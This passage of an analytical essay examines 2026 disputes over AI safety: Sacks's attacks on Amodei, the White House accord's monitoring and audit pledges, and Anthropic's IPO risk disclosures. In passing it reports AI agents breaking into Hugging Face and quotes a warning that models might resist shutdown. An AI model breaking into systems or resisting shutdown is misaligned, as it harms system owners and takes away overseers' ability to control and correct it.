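Sacks made his case more fully in an interview with CBS News that Monday. He said that the risks of AI "can be managed", that he wanted "to proceed safely", and that the companies were responsible for making their products safe. But he thought the public mood was "becoming a panic", and that political actors had an incentive to "amplify the fear" in an election season. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

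The election theory had some support, because Anthropic had given $40 million that year to the network that campaigned for AI rules in the midterms. Yet the break-ins were real, and Musk had little reason to help Democrats win an election. It would also have been odd for Anthropic to arrange an accusation against itself, although campaigners outside the company might have encouraged Coxon. The best evidence against the theory is that on 30 November, almost four weeks after the vote, Amodei published a second essay in which he asked for more than he had in the first. He may have been addressing the newly elected Congress, but the campaign that Sacks blamed was over.

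Sacks said of China that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead". Amodei had not proposed a pause. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent the theft of American models while companies slowed down. Sacks's argument is stronger against the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democracies would limit themselves and China might not. Whether those companies could stay ahead would depend on the length of the American lead. With a three-year lead, they could spend a year on safety and remain ahead, but a six-month lead would not cover the extra year Amodei wanted. CBS News wrote that China had rapidly closed the gap. Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead, partly because export controls would hold China back.

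The White House had accepted a small part of the third step. During the Chinese president's state visit that September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei later praised.

Sacks directed his most personal argument at Amodei. He said it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that the technology would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", as quoted by Asianet Newsable. He told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." This is a version of the argument that Anthropic's conduct is inconsistent with its warnings.

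The two men were closer on the principle than the exchange suggests. Amodei had written that companies should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all", and in November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small, not that AI is going to end humanity. His resignation would do nothing about a danger that comes from the race between companies, because his replacement would face the same competition.

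In the same interview, Sacks said that companies should not be "making the public afraid that they're doing a bad job". In October 2025 he had also complained about state laws; this time he objected only to the warning itself. But he attached no threat to the remark, and he was no longer the AI czar.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed a one-page agreement on guardrails with six executives. They were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

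In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promised four layers of checks. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess it, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The first promise includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump's signature suggests that he did not dismiss the summer's break-ins as a pretext for panic.

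The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord covers roughly the first of the three steps in Amodei's essay.

| Subject | Amodei's essay, 12 September | White House accord, 29 September |
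|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Permanent evaluators with employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Speed of development | Joint limits among companies in democracies | No limit |
| Other countries | Coordination with authoritarian governments where possible | No provision |
| Law | Governments should require outside evaluators | It "may make sense" to write the steps into law later |

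Both sides made concessions. Amodei signed an agreement that set no limit on the speed of AI development, and Trump signed it even though it raised the possibility of regulation. Zuckerberg, who had not supported pacing, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should make people more confident that AI "will work as intended".

### What the warnings cost

Anthropic's worst news that month was the D.C. Circuit's ruling on 25 September, but it upheld a designation the Pentagon had made in March. Two days after the ruling, Amodei had dinner with Trump, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report in Mint. He signed the accord two days after that. In February, by contrast, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude one day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

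Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, was investigating Anthropic and other AI companies. Officials could hardly have opened the inquiry in retaliation for Amodei's essay. It covered the whole industry, and Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, when Amodei had not yet written the essay.

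On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Its job includes consulting AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name reflects an order Trump had signed alongside the accord, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

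The Justice Department announced a matching task force on 5 November that may matter more to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases about AI, including cases against companies for fraud or other unlawful conduct. It also absorbs the task force that the department created in January to sue states over their AI laws, and it will advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". The administration had thus accepted that AI can be dangerous when criminals use it, but not the kind of law that Amodei wanted. The task force's remit does not single out companies that issue warnings.

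On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file with securities regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing listed the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The Greek site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reported that this could include investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect employees (*Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*).

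The long list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence than it sounds. Investors can sue a company that fails to disclose a risk, so its lawyers include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose many risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But Anthropic also cited events that had already happened: Trump's February ban, the Pentagon's designation and the June export controls. It said it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the ban and the designation. SpaceX had warned in its own filing that it could lose business if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Reuters judged Anthropic's disclosure broader, because it described harm that could spread to commercial customers and partners.

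The company earned less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, or under $650 million even at the $65 billion annual rate reported in August. The direct cost of official hostility was therefore small compared with the danger of another boycott.

The filing also shows that Anthropic was still warning of catastrophe, though in softer terms than Amodei had used in September. Anthropic did not name Trump or his administration, but it wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Newsbeast reports that the company attributed warnings of catastrophe to researchers and policymakers, whereas Amodei had described the danger in his own voice. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's report that the company had no plans to change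 its behaviour.

Investors bought the shares anyway, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Reuters had reported that the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion, but there is no evidence that politics contributed to the lower valuation.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he credited the White House accord with recommending similar steps to the whole industry. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposed a broad federal override of state AI laws, which put him at odds with the administration on the issue that had started the quarrel in 2025. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which pleased neither Sacks nor the people most afraid of AI. Thezvi complained that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence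 and that its example encouraged other companies to do the same.

### Why they spoke together

Executives may have felt safer speaking as a group. If officials intended to punish one company for warning about AI, and chose it at random from those that spoke, each of four companies would bear a quarter of the risk of speaking alone. An added risk of 20 per cent would fall to 5 per cent. In the earlier estimate, that is about the level at which Anthropic would break even between speaking and staying silent if half of its contractors' business were at stake.

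But officials have never chosen their targets at random. Sacks demanded Amodei's resignation, although Altman and Musk had just agreed with Amodei. Speaking together may have protected Altman and Musk, who could support Amodei's essay while he took the criticism, but it did little for him. He had also written about catastrophe in January and asked for binding rules in June, without waiting for other chief executives to join him.

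The July letter is better evidence of a commercial problem than of a political one. Its signatories acknowledged that rivals would overtake any developer that slowed down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. An executive therefore has a reason to ask for joint action even if he does not fear the White House.

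The other explanation is that events had made silence more damaging than warning. A developer whose agents have broken into another company will look careless if it says nothing about the danger. It also has to answer its staff and customers. More than a thousand employees across the industry had signed a letter, and customers may wonder what the developer's agents will do on their systems.

Altman's record fits this explanation well. He rejected compulsory testing in May 2025 and called for pacing in July 2026, both while Trump was president. In between, the administration had shown it would punish an AI company severely, which should have made him more cautious. But OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Amodei named the same break-in as one of his two reasons, and the accord's sentence about hacking suggests that it had worried the White House too. Zuckerberg, whose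 company had reported no comparable incident, did not ask for a slowdown.

Executives may also have changed their minds because the technology had changed. Amodei's other reason, the speed of AI progress, would have troubled him whether or not staying silent had drawbacks. Political calculation could have contributed too. After the Democratic victory in November, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) observed that technology companies still needed Trump for contracts but now risked investigation by Congress if they seemed too close to him. A careful executive could have anticipated this in September.

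A year without a serious incident would help to separate these explanations. If the break-ins drove the warnings, executives should talk less about danger after such a year, even if their rivals would still join them in warning. Altman would be a much better test of this than Amodei, because he has moved both toward and away from warning, while Amodei warned before the break-ins and would probably continue.
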